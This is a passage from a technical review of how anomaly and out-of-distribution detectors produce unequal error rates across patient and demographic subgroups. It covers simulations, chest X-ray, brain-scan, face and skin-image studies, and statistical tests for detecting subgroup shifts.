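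The argument is strongest for variance. Adding Gaussian measurement noise to a Gaussian feature produces another Gaussian with a larger variance. A detector that receives only the final values must therefore treat the extra spread the same way whether it came from a poor instrument or from real differences between people.

Ding and colleagues also tested the effect of outlier rates directly, using simulations in which the groups had different rates from the start and the total number of outliers was fixed. The pattern of errors was similar to the one they had produced by deleting outliers from group B.

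The argument about sparsity is stronger for some detectors than for others. The masking equation shows how LOF can miss outliers in a naturally sparse group of any size. The size experiment on Isolation Forest changed both the spacing and the number of people, and the exact formula suggests that the number matters more. Ding and colleagues also cite their variance tests as evidence about sparsity, but increasing variance creates extreme values as well as wider spacing.

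The conclusion that accurate data do not guarantee equal error rates still holds. If 2% of a hospital's patients are under 30, each isolation tree will contain only about five of them, even when the dataset is perfectly representative. Every detector in the study performed poorly on at least one of the changes, so the fault does not necessarily lie with Isolation Forest in particular. Errors arise when a detector's assumption about what outliers look like does not fit a group.

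Knowing the cause still matters when choosing a remedy, because a hospital can repair a faulty instrument but not natural variation between patients. If it has too few records from young patients, though, collecting more could help whether the shortage came from biased collection or from the population itself. *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) presents changes to data as a supplement to changes in models.

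Ding and colleagues argue that unequal flag rates can be appropriate if one group really commits a particular crime more often. But they also warn that arrest records can overstate offending among African Americans because of racial disparities in arrests. A detector trained on such records could make unequal policing look like a real difference in offending, and the feature values alone would not show which explanation was right.

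### From a simulation to new patients

Ding and colleagues used simulated data because nobody knows exactly which biases a real dataset contains. Simulation makes their comparisons clear, but they tested only two widely separated groups, with simple distributions and one flaw at a time. A hospital's data might have too few young patients, noisy measurements of them and several distinct subgroups all at once, and the study does not show how these problems would combine.

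The detectors also searched for outliers in the same dataset they used to learn what was normal, whereas a hospital's detector compares each new patient with past records. This difference matters most for masking, in which similar outliers make each other look normal. The training data contains no similar cases of a new disease unless some entered the records unnoticed. LOF may therefore be less prone to missing clustered outliers in a sparse group when it assesses new patients, but Isolation Forest and the autoencoder would still have learned from few examples of small groups.

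No independent team seems to have repeated the simulation. *FAIROD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2020) includes an earlier simulation that agrees with the results for Isolation Forest and the autoencoder, but the two studies share an author, Leman Akoglu. In the earlier simulation, as the majority grew relative to the minority, the minority's scores rose and the detector flagged the minority more often.

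Shekhar and colleagues also tested a plain autoencoder on four real datasets and two simulated ones, all with a majority four times the size of the minority. On a scale where 1 means equal flag rates, their results imply an average of about 0.11. This suggests that large disparities are not limited to the later simulation, but it doesn't identify their cause. In one of the real datasets, the groups were also simulated.

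*Picket* (2020), a system for removing corrupted records from tables, gave less worrying results on census and marketing data. For most attributes tested, the share of clean records it kept differed by less than 5 percentage points between majority and minority groups, though some gaps were larger. Even a 5-point gap can matter when false alarms are rare, since the false-alarm rate could be 7% for one group and 2% for another.

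Later work has examined related questions without settling this one. The experiments in Livanos and Davidson's *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) did not support their expectation that poor compressibility would be the main cause of unequal errors on face images. *Fairness-Aware Anomaly Detection via Fair Projection* (2025) analyses what assumptions would make equal treatment of groups possible when a detector is trained without labelled outliers.

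## Subgroup error rates measured on X-rays, brain scans and faces

Simulations can isolate a cause of unequal flag rates, but researchers need data from real people to measure how unequal the rates are in practice. Medical images are useful for this because radiologists' reports indicate which patients were healthy. In *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on healthy chest X-rays and varied the share from each sex, age group and race. A group's results improved almost linearly as its share grew, but results still differed between groups when their shares were equal.

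### Healthy X-rays in different proportions

The X-rays came from three public collections: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health, and CheXpert from Stanford. Meissen and colleagues compared men with women, and patients aged 31 or younger with those 61 or older. They compared Black with white patients only in MIMIC-CXR, because the other collections had no race data or too few images for this test.

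For each comparison, one group's share of the images ranged from 0 to 100% across the training sets. The total number of images stayed the same, so every extra X-ray of a woman replaced one of a man. The test sets contained equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients, and equal numbers from each group.

Meissen and colleagues mainly used the Structural Feature Autoencoder (FAE), a detector that reconstructs the features a neural network extracts from an image instead of the image's pixels. A second detector showed the same linear pattern. They repeated every experiment with ten random starting points and trained 1,560 models in all.

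### Subgroup-AUROC

They needed a measure that would fall if a group's healthy members got unusually high scores. A separate AUROC for each group may not fall, because it compares the group's diseased members only with its own healthy members. Adding the same amount to every score in the group leaves it unchanged.

That would be acceptable if each group had its own threshold. But Meissen and colleagues object that the hospital may not know a patient's group, or may have too few patients to set a threshold for every combination of sex, age and race.

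Their alternative, subgroup-AUROC or sAUROC, counts true positives over the whole population P but false positives only within the subgroup s:

$$\text{sAUROC}(s)=\int_0^1 \text{TPR}_P\bigl(\text{FPR}_s^{-1}(x)\bigr)\,dx$$

Here $\text{FPR}_s^{-1}(x)$ is the threshold that flags a share x of the subgroup's healthy members, and $\text{TPR}_P$ is the share of all diseased patients above that threshold. The result is the probability that a random diseased patient from any group scores higher than a random healthy member of the subgroup.

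Suppose healthy men's scores average 0 and diseased men's average 1, both Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Women's scores follow the same pattern but are 0.5 higher. The ordinary AUROC is 0.76 for both sexes. With equal numbers of diseased men and women, the sAUROC is 0.81 for men and 0.70 for women.

sAUROC covers false alarms but not misses. With a threshold of 1, this detector flags 31% of healthy women and 16% of healthy men, and it catches 69% of diseased women but only 50% of diseased men. Men have the better sAUROC because they have fewer false alarms, even though the detector misses a larger share of diseased men.

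Real classifiers trained to recognise particular diseases often behave like this example. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models on patients from the Boston and Stanford collections. Within each hospital, no model's AUROC differed significantly between race groups. But at the shared threshold, false-positive rates differed significantly in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 percentage points in Boston and 6 at Stanford. The group with the fewest false positives also tended to have the most misses.

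The models may still have ranked patients better in some groups than in others. In Boston, the AUROC gap typically had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant, so the tests could have missed smaller differences.

### Predicting the effect of a new mix

For the X-ray detectors, the correlation between a group's share of the training images and its sAUROC averaged 0.979 for sex, 0.971 for age and 0.682 for race. The average for race is lower because the correlation for white patients was only 0.398.

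Increasing a group's share of the training images from none to all raised its sAUROC by an average of 0.089 for women, 0.050 for men, 0.074 for younger patients and 0.040 for older ones. The relationship was so nearly linear that Meissen and colleagues could predict the result for any mix by drawing a line between the two extremes, with an average error of about 0.006 for sex and age and 0.0045 for race.

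For example, suppose a hospital trains one detector only on men and another only on women. Women's sAUROC is 0.556 with the first and 0.645 with the second, while men's is 0.735 and 0.685. The hospital wants to know what would happen if 20% of the images came from women. The line gives

$$0.556+0.2\,(0.645-0.556)\approx 0.574$$

for women and 0.725 for men, a gap of about 0.15. With 80% women, the predictions are 0.627 and 0.695, a gap of about 0.07. Even with only women in the training set, men would still be 0.04 ahead. These numbers combine the average slopes with the actual results for equal shares on ChestX-ray14, which were 0.60 for women and 0.71 for men.

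The slopes are shallow. If a hospital raised the share of young patients in its training data from 2% to 15%, their sAUROC would rise by only 0.01, based on the average slope. The prediction error is also an average over all the mixes, so the error may be larger for rare groups, whose share of the training data is near zero.

### Gaps that remain with equal shares

When men and women each made up half of the training images, sAUROC was significantly higher for men in all three collections. It was also higher for older patients than for younger ones in two collections, but in MIMIC-CXR it was higher for younger patients (0.73 versus 0.63). Only the comparison by race showed no significant gap.

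Meissen and colleagues found the smallest performance gap between men and women when the training data was 70% women on CheXpert, 80% on MIMIC-CXR and 100% on ChestX-ray14. The gap narrowed partly because the detector got worse for men. Based on the average slopes, going from 50% to 80% women raises women's sAUROC by about 0.027 and lowers men's by 0.015.

They suggest that healthy images of some groups are harder for a detector to learn, but they did not test this. Wrong labels are another possible explanation. Software extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and such labels are known to be least reliable for the oldest patients. If a patient labelled healthy was ill, a correct flag would count as a false alarm.

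The gaps grew when Meissen and colleagues combined attributes. For this test they trained on an uncontrolled sample of healthy patients from the Boston hospital. Men's sAUROC was 0.042 higher than women's among the young and 0.085 higher among the old. Young men's sAUROC was about 0.15 higher than old women's, roughly 0.04 more than the sum of the sex gap among the young and the age gap among men. Scarcity does not obviously explain the older patients' lower sAUROC, since the average age in this collection was 60.

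*How do deep-learning models generalize across populations?* (2024), a study of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, compared anomaly scores for African American and non-Hispanic white patients after training on one group, on equal numbers of both, or on everyone. Training on equal numbers led to fewer differences between the groups' scores among people in the same state of health. One of the three methods showed no obvious separation between the groups with any of the training mixes.

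### Age, sex and scanner in brain imaging

Brain scans show that the direction of a bias can depend on the kind of image. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) compared eight detectors trained on nearly 3,000 scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89. They tested them on about 2,200 scans, roughly half from healthy people and the rest from patients with tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis or other damage to the brain's white matter.

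These detectors flag individual voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan, so a false-positive rate of 1% means the detector wrongly flagged 1% of a healthy brain, not 1% of healthy people. Frotscher and colleagues chose each threshold using a separate set of 92 scans with lesions, taking the value at which the flagged areas best matched the true lesions.

The table shows false-positive rates for five of the detectors on T1-weighted scans, a common type of brain image. The first three columns come from healthy groups scanned on different machines, and the last two from a dataset on ageing.

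| Detector | 1.5-tesla scanners | 3-tesla scanners, some probably unfamiliar | Scans like the training data | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disyre | 0.08% | 0.20% | 0.04% | 0.14% | 0.10% |
| ANDi | 0.48% | 0.58% | 0.38% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| PatchCore | 1.84% | 0.47% | 0.03% | 0.17% | 0.11% |
| FAE | 1.44% | 1.23% | 0.22% | 1.05% | 0.60% |
| RIAD | 12.3% | 10.6% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 12.5% |

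Error rates often differed far more between scanners than between sexes. PatchCore's error rate was nearly 60 times as high on scans from 1.5-tesla scanners as on scans like its training data. Frotscher and colleagues attribute the poor results on these scanners to lower image quality and to the small number of such scans in the training data. But the groups also contained different people, so demographics could explain some of the difference.

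All eight detectors flagged significantly more of the brain in men than in women, and more in older people than in younger people. Age had no significant effect on how well seven of the eight located tumours. Older people therefore got more false alarms without a clear loss of accuracy on real lesions, at least for this one disease.

Frotscher and colleagues found that the most accurate detectors were among the least biased, but this result depends on how bias is measured. They used Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the typical variation between people. By that measure, Disyre had a small sex bias (0.13) and RIAD had a much larger one (0.58). But Disyre flagged 37% more voxels in men than in women, while RIAD flagged only 13% more. Disyre's d is small because its false-positive rate varied so much from person to person.

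The sex bias on brain scans was the reverse of that on X-rays, where women were at a disadvantage. FAE, which was also the main detector in the X-ray study, had the largest sex bias of the eight detectors on brain scans, measured by Cohen's d. So neither sex is inherently harder for this detector to learn.

The age effect has two plausible causes. Frotscher and colleagues think the detectors mistake normal ageing for disease. But about 58% of the training scans came from two collections of younger people, one of young adults and one on brain development, so the training data may also have included too few older brains. The study did not vary the mix of ages in the training data, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

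### More scans or a different mix

Frotscher and colleagues also retrained detectors on 92 scans, 3% of the original number. Lesion detection stayed almost the same for every detector in this test except UniAD. False-positive rates on familiar scans changed noticeably only for UniAD and IterMask. The researchers conclude that the algorithms limit performance more than the amount of data does. The comparison reveals little about PatchCore, which also used only 92 scans in the main experiment.

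This result is compatible with the effect of the training mix on X-rays, because Meissen and colleagues changed the proportions while keeping the total number of images fixed, whereas Frotscher and colleagues changed the total. Training an autoencoder on thirty times as many images in the same proportions would not change each group's influence on the total training error.

The test of smaller training sets was also poorly suited to showing whether extra data helps rare groups, because it measured false positives in 92 healthy people whose scans resembled the training data and did not separate them by age or sex. Extra data might have helped more with the oldest patients or with unfamiliar scanners.

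Neither study tested adding images of an underrepresented group while keeping all the existing ones, which is what a hospital would most likely do. Meissen and colleagues' slopes combine the benefit of adding one group with the effect of removing another.

### Which faces get flagged

Photographs of faces come with many more labels than medical images. Livanos and Davidson used 50,000 photographs of celebrities from the CelebA dataset and about 13,000 of public figures from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). The two sets have 111 labels in total, such as "male", "bald" or "wearing hat". Nobody had labeled which faces were true outliers, so the researchers could compare flag rates but not rates of false alarms or misses.

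They tested an autoencoder and Deep SVDD, a neural network that learns to place all training images near one central point. Deep SVDD's score for an image is its squared distance from that point. For each label a, they calculated the *disparate impact ratio*:

$$\text{DIR}(a)=\max\left\{\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid a)}{P(\text{flag}\mid \text{not }a)},\ \frac{P(\text{flag}\mid \text{not }a)}{P(\text{flag}\mid a)}\right\}$$

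A ratio of 1 means equal flag rates. Because the formula takes the larger of the two fractions, the ratio does not show which group the detector flagged more often. A value of 2 for "young" could mean that the detector flagged young people at twice the rate of everyone else, or at half the rate.

The ratio was below 1.2 for over 70% of the 222 combinations of label and detector. The exceptions on CelebA depended heavily on the detector.

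| Label | Autoencoder | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing a hat | 1.65 | 5.04 |
| Beard | 3.20 | 1.27 |
| Chubby | 2.99 | 1.16 |
| Young | 2.00 | 1.09 |
| Grey hair | 1.05 | 2.45 |
| Bald | 1.16 | 2.35 |
| Male | 1.12 | 1.16 |

Livanos and Davidson list hat wearers and people labelled "chubby" among the few groups that the detectors always treated unfairly. Their figures do not support this for the "chubby" group, because Deep SVDD's ratio on CelebA was under 1.2.

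The ratios for sex are also much smaller than earlier work suggested. In a 2021 study that Davidson co-wrote, 20 of the 32 most anomalous celebrity faces were men, compared with 11 of the 32 most normal ones. The extremes of a ranking can be less balanced than the whole flagged group. CelebA has no race labels, but on LFW the ratio for "Black" was 1.12 with the autoencoder and 1.35 with Deep SVDD.

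The average ratio was 1.4 on CelebA and 1.13 on LFW. Deep SVDD was less fair than the autoencoder. Livanos and Davidson suggest that unfairness is more likely when the dataset or the detector has a narrow definition of normal. Their explanation is plausible, but two datasets and two detectors are too few to establish it.

### Four proposed causes

Livanos and Davidson proposed four reasons for unequal flag rates and chose a measurement for each:

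- *Incompressibility* means that a group's images are hard to compress and rebuild. They measured it by comparing the group's average reconstruction error with everyone else's.
- *Small samples* leave a detector with few examples of a group. The measurement was how far the label was from an even split.
- *Variable irrelevant features*, such as hats and backgrounds, can make a group look unusual. They estimated how much of the reconstruction error came from outside the face.
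- *Wrong group labels* can make a group seem overflagged. For these they relied on other researchers' estimates of how often each label was wrong.

Livanos and Davidson expected irrelevant features, wrong labels and sample size to act through incompressibility. For example, a group with many kinds of hat would be hard to compress, so the detector would flag it. Incompressibility did correlate most strongly with the disparate impact ratio, followed by irrelevant features, wrong labels and sample size. But it did not make the other three redundant, so the researchers abandoned the idea that everything worked through it.

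The strongest correlation is the least informative, at least for the autoencoder, because it does little to explain why a group's error was high. The autoencoder's score is the reconstruction error, so a group with a higher average error will usually have more members above the threshold.

The measure of wrong labels is supposed to range from 0 to 1, but its value for "blurry" on CelebA is 1.018.

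Livanos and Davidson then combined the four measurements into one model to explain the ratios. For each label, the model uses whichever measurement fits best. For instance, the autoencoder easily compressed images of people with bags under their eyes, yet their ratio was 1.31. Variation in irrelevant features fitted this ratio better, so the model used that measurement. Choosing the best fit requires already knowing the ratio, so the model can't predict the ratio for a new group.

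With four explanations to choose from, one will often fit by chance. To check for this, Livanos and Davidson generated 10,000 sets of artificial measurements, each with the same individual correlations as the real ones. None matched the real combined result for the autoencoder, and only five did for Deep SVDD. This is reasonable evidence that the measurements complement one another, but not that they cause unequal flag rates, because Livanos and Davidson never changed any of them, for example by removing hats or adding bearded faces.

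The weak correlation with sample size is consistent with the simulations in which an autoencoder flagged a group too often after the group was made smaller. The simulated groups differed strongly in several features, whereas a rare label on a photograph may have little effect on the rest of the image.

### Skin tone, disease and age

Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, ran an early test of whether detectors flag underrepresented people more readily. They trained a skin-image classifier on a collection with very few images of dark skin, then tested six detection methods on two skin conditions left out of training and on a set of photographs taken under different imaging conditions. In 13 of the 18 comparisons, AUROC was highest for out-of-distribution images of dark skin.

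Ten of those 13 results involve the two unfamiliar conditions, which had only ten and nine images of dark skin. With nine images, an AUROC of 0.77 has a standard error of about 0.09. In the six comparisons on photographs, which included 326 of dark skin, AUROC was highest for dark skin three times. The study divided only the foreign images by skin tone, so it did not measure whether detectors raised more false alarms on valid images of dark skin.

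More recent work on skin has mostly tested classifiers. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of unfamiliar diseases and skin tone, which often change together when a model moves to a new clinic. A model trained on skin cancer had a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over categories) of 0.62 on familiar diseases and 0.21 on a set dominated by unfamiliar ones. Across the four models tested, the gap between skin tones was 0.10 to 0.18, and the worst-served group was not always the same.

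The gap between skin tones could largely be chance, because each test group had only 55 to 77 images. If a model were right 65% of the time in three groups of 65 images, its accuracy in the best and worst groups would still differ by about 10 percentage points on average. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant difference by skin type in any of their eight skin-cancer classifiers, though their tests could have missed moderate gaps. A detector may also flag patients with dark skin more often because they have different diseases, so a fair comparison needs patients with the same conditions.

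Broad categories can also hide differences between individuals. In *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025), which measured skin colour on a continuous scale, classifiers tended to be more accurate for skin colours that had more training images of similar colours. They could therefore be less accurate for a person with an uncommon skin colour, even within the largest skin-type category.

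In Lotfinia and colleagues' tests, error rates differed more by age than by skin tone. Among their skin-cancer classifiers, the median gap in false-positive rates between age groups was 32 percentage points. *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a heart-diagnosis model whose training began with anomaly detection. The model wrongly classified 22% of healthy children under 10 and 15% of healthy people over 90, but less than 10% of those in between. The rates for men and women differed by less than two percentage points.

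## Shifts and spurious features that detectors miss

Misses can be harder to notice than false alarms, because nothing prompts anyone to re-examine an input that the detector accepted. Some misses happen because the detector scores inputs one at a time, while the change is in the proportions of different kinds of input. Others happen because the score comes from a classifier whose features don't capture what makes an input unlike the training data.

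### Ordinary inputs in unusual numbers

A *subgroup shift* changes how common subgroups are without introducing any new kind of input. For example, the new university raises the hospital's share of patients under 30 from 2% to 15%. Such a change may not show up in the scores for individual inputs.

Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Hidden in Plain Sight* using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They tested ODIN, a detector that scores each image by the classifier's softmax confidence, after rescaling the logits and slightly altering the image to raise that confidence. They set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary digits. When the classifier had trained on every digit except 5, ODIN caught 80% of the fives, with an AUROC of 0.96. When the classifier had trained on all ten digits and the new images were all fives, ODIN caught 4%, with an AUROC of 0.44.

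The 4% figure is about right for a detector of foreign inputs, because the fives were valid and ODIN flagged them about as often as other digits. But if the classifier had classified fives poorly, its accuracy would have fallen well below its validation results without any warning.

Counting flags over time helps only if the growing group has an unusual flag rate. In the earlier calibration example, the detector flagged 75% of patients under 30 and less than 4% of everyone else, so the new university would raise the overall flag rate from 5% to about 14%. The hospital would notice the increase but couldn't tell from it whether it was seeing more students or a new disease. In the example with the fives, the flag rate fell only from 5% to 4%, and reliably detecting that drop would take about 3,500 images.

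### Testing a batch

The alternative is to compare a batch of new inputs with a batch from validation and test whether both could have come from the same distribution. If someone has recorded the relevant attribute, counting is enough. Suppose the hospital raises an alarm whenever a batch of 30 new patients includes three or more who are younger than 30. This rule would detect the rise to 15% about 85% of the time, and about 2% of batches would trigger a false alarm if nothing had changed. More elaborate tests are needed when nobody has recorded the attribute.

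The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) relies on a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. For m validation images $x_i$ and m new images $y_i$, the estimate of its square is

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\bigl[k(x_i,x_j)-2\,k(x_i,y_j)+k(y_i,y_j)\bigr]$$

The first and last terms measure similarity within each batch, and the middle one measures similarity between batches. If both batches come from the same distribution, the terms cancel on average.

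A simple kernel equals 1 if two patients are both under 30 or both 30 or older, and 0 otherwise. Two random patients from before the university opened match 96.1% of the time, and two from afterwards match 74.5% of the time. A random patient from before matches one from afterwards 83.6% of the time. The squared MMD is therefore 0.961 + 0.745 − 2 × 0.836, or about 0.034, even though no single patient is unusual.

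A permutation test checks whether a value that large could be due to chance. It pools the two batches, splits the inputs at random into two new batches, recalculates the MMD, and repeats this many times. If the original value is higher than 95% of the values from the shuffled batches, the test raises an alarm.

Comparing images pixel by pixel measures similarity poorly, and *Failing Loudly* (2018) notes that kernel tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows. Koch and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to supply the kernel, maximizing the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between validation images and new ones. They ran the test on separate images from both groups, since a network can always find some difference between two particular sets.

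Their other test looks only at the classifier's outputs. For each class c, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of that class's softmax probability in the two batches:

$$t_c=\sup_s\,\lvert F_{X,c}(s)-F_{Y,c}(s)\rvert$$

The test applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of classes. With five classes and 100 images in each batch, a gap must exceed about 0.23 to be significant at the 5% level. With 500 images in each batch, the threshold falls to about 0.10. The test needs no training on new images, but it can detect only shifts that change the model's predictions.

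### Tissue slides and retinal photographs

The 2022 study also used Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from five hospitals whose staining methods differ visibly. Koch and colleagues over-represented images from one hospital by factors of 5, 10 and 100, and concluded that the trained kernel detects subgroup shifts reliably.

In *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) repeated the work with new images that all came from a single hospital. Such a shift could raise or lower a tumour detector's accuracy: one trained on images from all five hospitals was right 86% of the time overall, but between 76% and 93% of the time at individual hospitals. The kernel test performed well with batches of about 50 images or more. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was much weaker, and its success varied from hospital to hospital.

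The best method, which the earlier study had left out, trains a second classifier to distinguish validation images from new ones and then compares the classifier's average output on held-out images from each source. If the sources have the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than guess. On the tissue images, the method detected all the single-hospital shifts very reliably.

These batches are easier for the test to handle than real ones would be. The researchers drew the images, small patches cut from whole slides, independently from everything available. A hospital's next 100 patches might come from only two or three patients and resemble one another for that reason alone. A test that assumes independent images could then raise an alarm when nothing had changed.

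In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) examined 130,486 retinal photographs from diabetes patients in California. Their model graded retinal damage. Its sensitivity for cases that need a specialist ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, though the group with the lowest sensitivity had only 261 test images.

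The 2023 and 2024 studies used the same photographs but gave the second classifier different amounts of training data. The table shows how often that classifier detected each shift, at a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Each new batch contained only the subgroup named. The ethnicity figures are averages over separate shifts, each to a single ethnic group.

| New batch contains only | Full training set, batch of 100 | Full training set, batch of 500 | 1,000 training images, batch of 100 | 1,000 training images, batch of 500 |
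|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lower-quality images | 100% | 100% | 81% | 100% |
| One ethnic group | 99% | 100% | 84% | 93% |
| Women | 78% | 100% | 8% | 4% |

With 1,000 training images, the classifier detected the shift to women no more often than it raised false alarms. In the 2024 study, it needed 30,000 training images to reach a detection rate of 79% with batches of 500. Those images need no diagnoses, but many must come from the changed population, so a subtle shift could go on for a long time before a hospital had enough data to detect it. By contrast, all the tests detected a shift to unreadable images, which were absent from the validation data, with 100 training images and batches of 50 to 200.

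Shifts towards ethnic groups that were rare in the validation data were easier to detect than a shift towards Latin American patients, who made up about 70% of it. This is partly because a batch of only Latin American patients replaces about 30% of the usual mix, while a batch of only Asian patients replaces about 95%. Koch and colleagues add that a shift towards a rare group resembles a shift towards inputs unlike the training data.

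Partial shifts are harder to detect. In the 2023 study, the second classifier still detected the quality shift reliably when the researchers over-represented lower-quality images by a factor of five, while the other two tests did much worse. But if that factor multiplies each image's chance of selection, the share of lower-quality images rose from an already large 40% to about 77%. The hospital's rise from 2% to 15% is a factor of nearly nine on the same scale, but most of each batch would look the same as before.

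### After an alarm

A shift does not always make a model less accurate. The retinal model graded 89% of excellent-quality images correctly, compared with 87% overall, so a clinic with a better camera could trigger an alarm even as the model graded its images more accurately. Koch and colleagues treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. A hospital that tested a new batch every week at the 5% significance level would get two or three false alarms a year.

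*Automatic dataset shift identification to support* (2024) aims to narrow that investigation by identifying whether the change is in how common each diagnosis is, in the images themselves, or in both. Its detector combines the diagnostic model's outputs with features from a separate network trained on images without labels. The separate network helps because the diagnostic model's outputs may not change when the images do.

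### What a classifier's features leave out

Detectors that score single inputs have the same weakness if they depend on a classifier. Li and colleagues argue that such detectors measure the wrong thing, because neither unusual features nor an uncertain classifier shows that an input came from a different distribution. In their example, a classifier doesn't need to learn what an airplane looks like to separate cats from dogs.

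In a similar test, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Telling cats from vehicles does not require the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the two animals overlapped heavily in the network's features. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

To estimate how much of the error any distance score could avoid, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both valid and foreign images, which a real detector could not do. Even with the largest network they tested, the classifier's AUROC for separating ImageNet photographs from the most similar foreign set was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because they tested only a linear classifier on the network's last features. A more flexible method or features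 from earlier layers might still succeed. On medical images, the many-layer Mahalanobis score in OpenMIBOOD did far better than the single-layer one.

Even where the features contain a useful difference, the detector has no information about which directions matter. Keeping only the directions that best distinguished a particular foreign dataset from the training data raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others.

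Confidence scores can flag valid images as foreign and accept foreign images as valid. Models have low confidence on valid photographs that show several objects, because more than one label could apply, and the scores separated these photographs from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Foreign images of striped textures got the same range of confidence as valid photographs. Across 14 networks, confidence-based scores missed more than 60% of foreign images on average at a threshold that accepted 95% of valid ones.

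Li and colleagues report a similar failure for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It failed to flag over 95% of the examples from a second dataset as unlike its training data. However, that dataset poses the same task with the same three possible answers, so a user might well want the model to accept those examples.

### Remedies that Li and colleagues reject

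Li and colleagues also respond to the main proposals for fixing these detectors. Adding a distance score to a confidence score helped with some networks and datasets but not others, and it can't help when inputs from outside the training distribution have the same features as inputs from within it.

Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure how much a prediction could change given the limited training data. This uncertainty shrinks as valid data accumulate, whether or not foreign inputs exist. In one experiment, a Bayesian classifier became worse at detecting foreign images as its training set grew.

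Another proposal is to train the classifier to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images. This improved detection on most test sets with new categories, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on altered versions of familiar images, which a user would want the classifier to handle.

Adding an "anything else" category worked only when the training images in that category resembled the unfamiliar images in the test. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra category. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans but was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

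They extend their objection to density scores with a one-dimensional example. Suppose valid values are Gaussian with a mean of 0, foreign values have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although 2 is far more likely to be foreign. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A model that wrongly places the valid data at very low values ranks higher values as more unusual and gets an AUROC of 0.92. A more accurate model of the valid data can therefore be worse at detecting foreign values.

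The argument shows only that these scores are not guaranteed to work in every case. Li and colleagues found that training on more varied data helps, because the network then learns more features that might distinguish an unexpected input. The gains slow for unexpected images that closely resemble valid ones.

### Why detectors catch red ink and miss black ink

Detectors can be better at catching a foreign object in an image when it looks like what the classifier examines. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied a skin lesion classifier on photographs with ink marks, which were absent from its training data. The lesions are reddish, and the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. They named the effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in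 white shirts often failed to see someone in a black gorilla suit.

Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detectors on skin photographs, and most were worse at detecting ink marks and colour charts whose colours were unlike those of lesions. This contradicts the usual assumption that foreign inputs are harder to detect the more they resemble valid ones. The average loss in AUROC was 7.1 percentage points for methods that use a network's inner features and 1.5 points for those that use its final layers or outputs.

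The researchers recoloured the charts digitally to check that the pattern did not come from other differences between the photographs, and found the same effect. They also reversed it in chest X-rays. With a classifier trained to detect enlarged hearts, which appear bright, bright squares were about 6% easier to detect than dark ones. After they darkened the hearts in the images and retrained the classifier, dark squares became easier to detect, by about 4%.

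Methods based on outputs are not the better choice overall, despite their smaller loss. On colour charts unlike the lesions, their median AUROC was about 0.57, compared with 0.85 for methods based on inner features. On ink unlike the lesions, methods based on outputs did better, with 0.72 compared with 0.64. All these results use the best settings for each detector, which a hospital could not choose without examples of the objects it wanted to detect.

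Failing to detect such ink matters because the lesion classifier's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink.

Anthony and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how Mahalanobis distance and similar scores give less weight to deviations in directions where valid images vary widely. In the lesion classifier, the directions that best separated lesion-coloured objects from others tended to be those where valid images varied most (rank correlation 0.47). A large difference in colour could therefore add little to the score.

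Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions, which the researchers identified from the colour charts, narrowed the gap for ink. This fix requires examples of foreign objects in different colours, and it addresses only colour differences. Varying the colours of training images was less dependable because it improved some detectors and harmed others. Strong variation also lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

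### Familiar backgrounds and unusual combinations

A *spurious feature* correlates with a label in the training data but does not determine it. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a classifier can often get the right answer from the background. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, formalised how spurious features affect detectors by separating the features that define a class from those that only accompany it.

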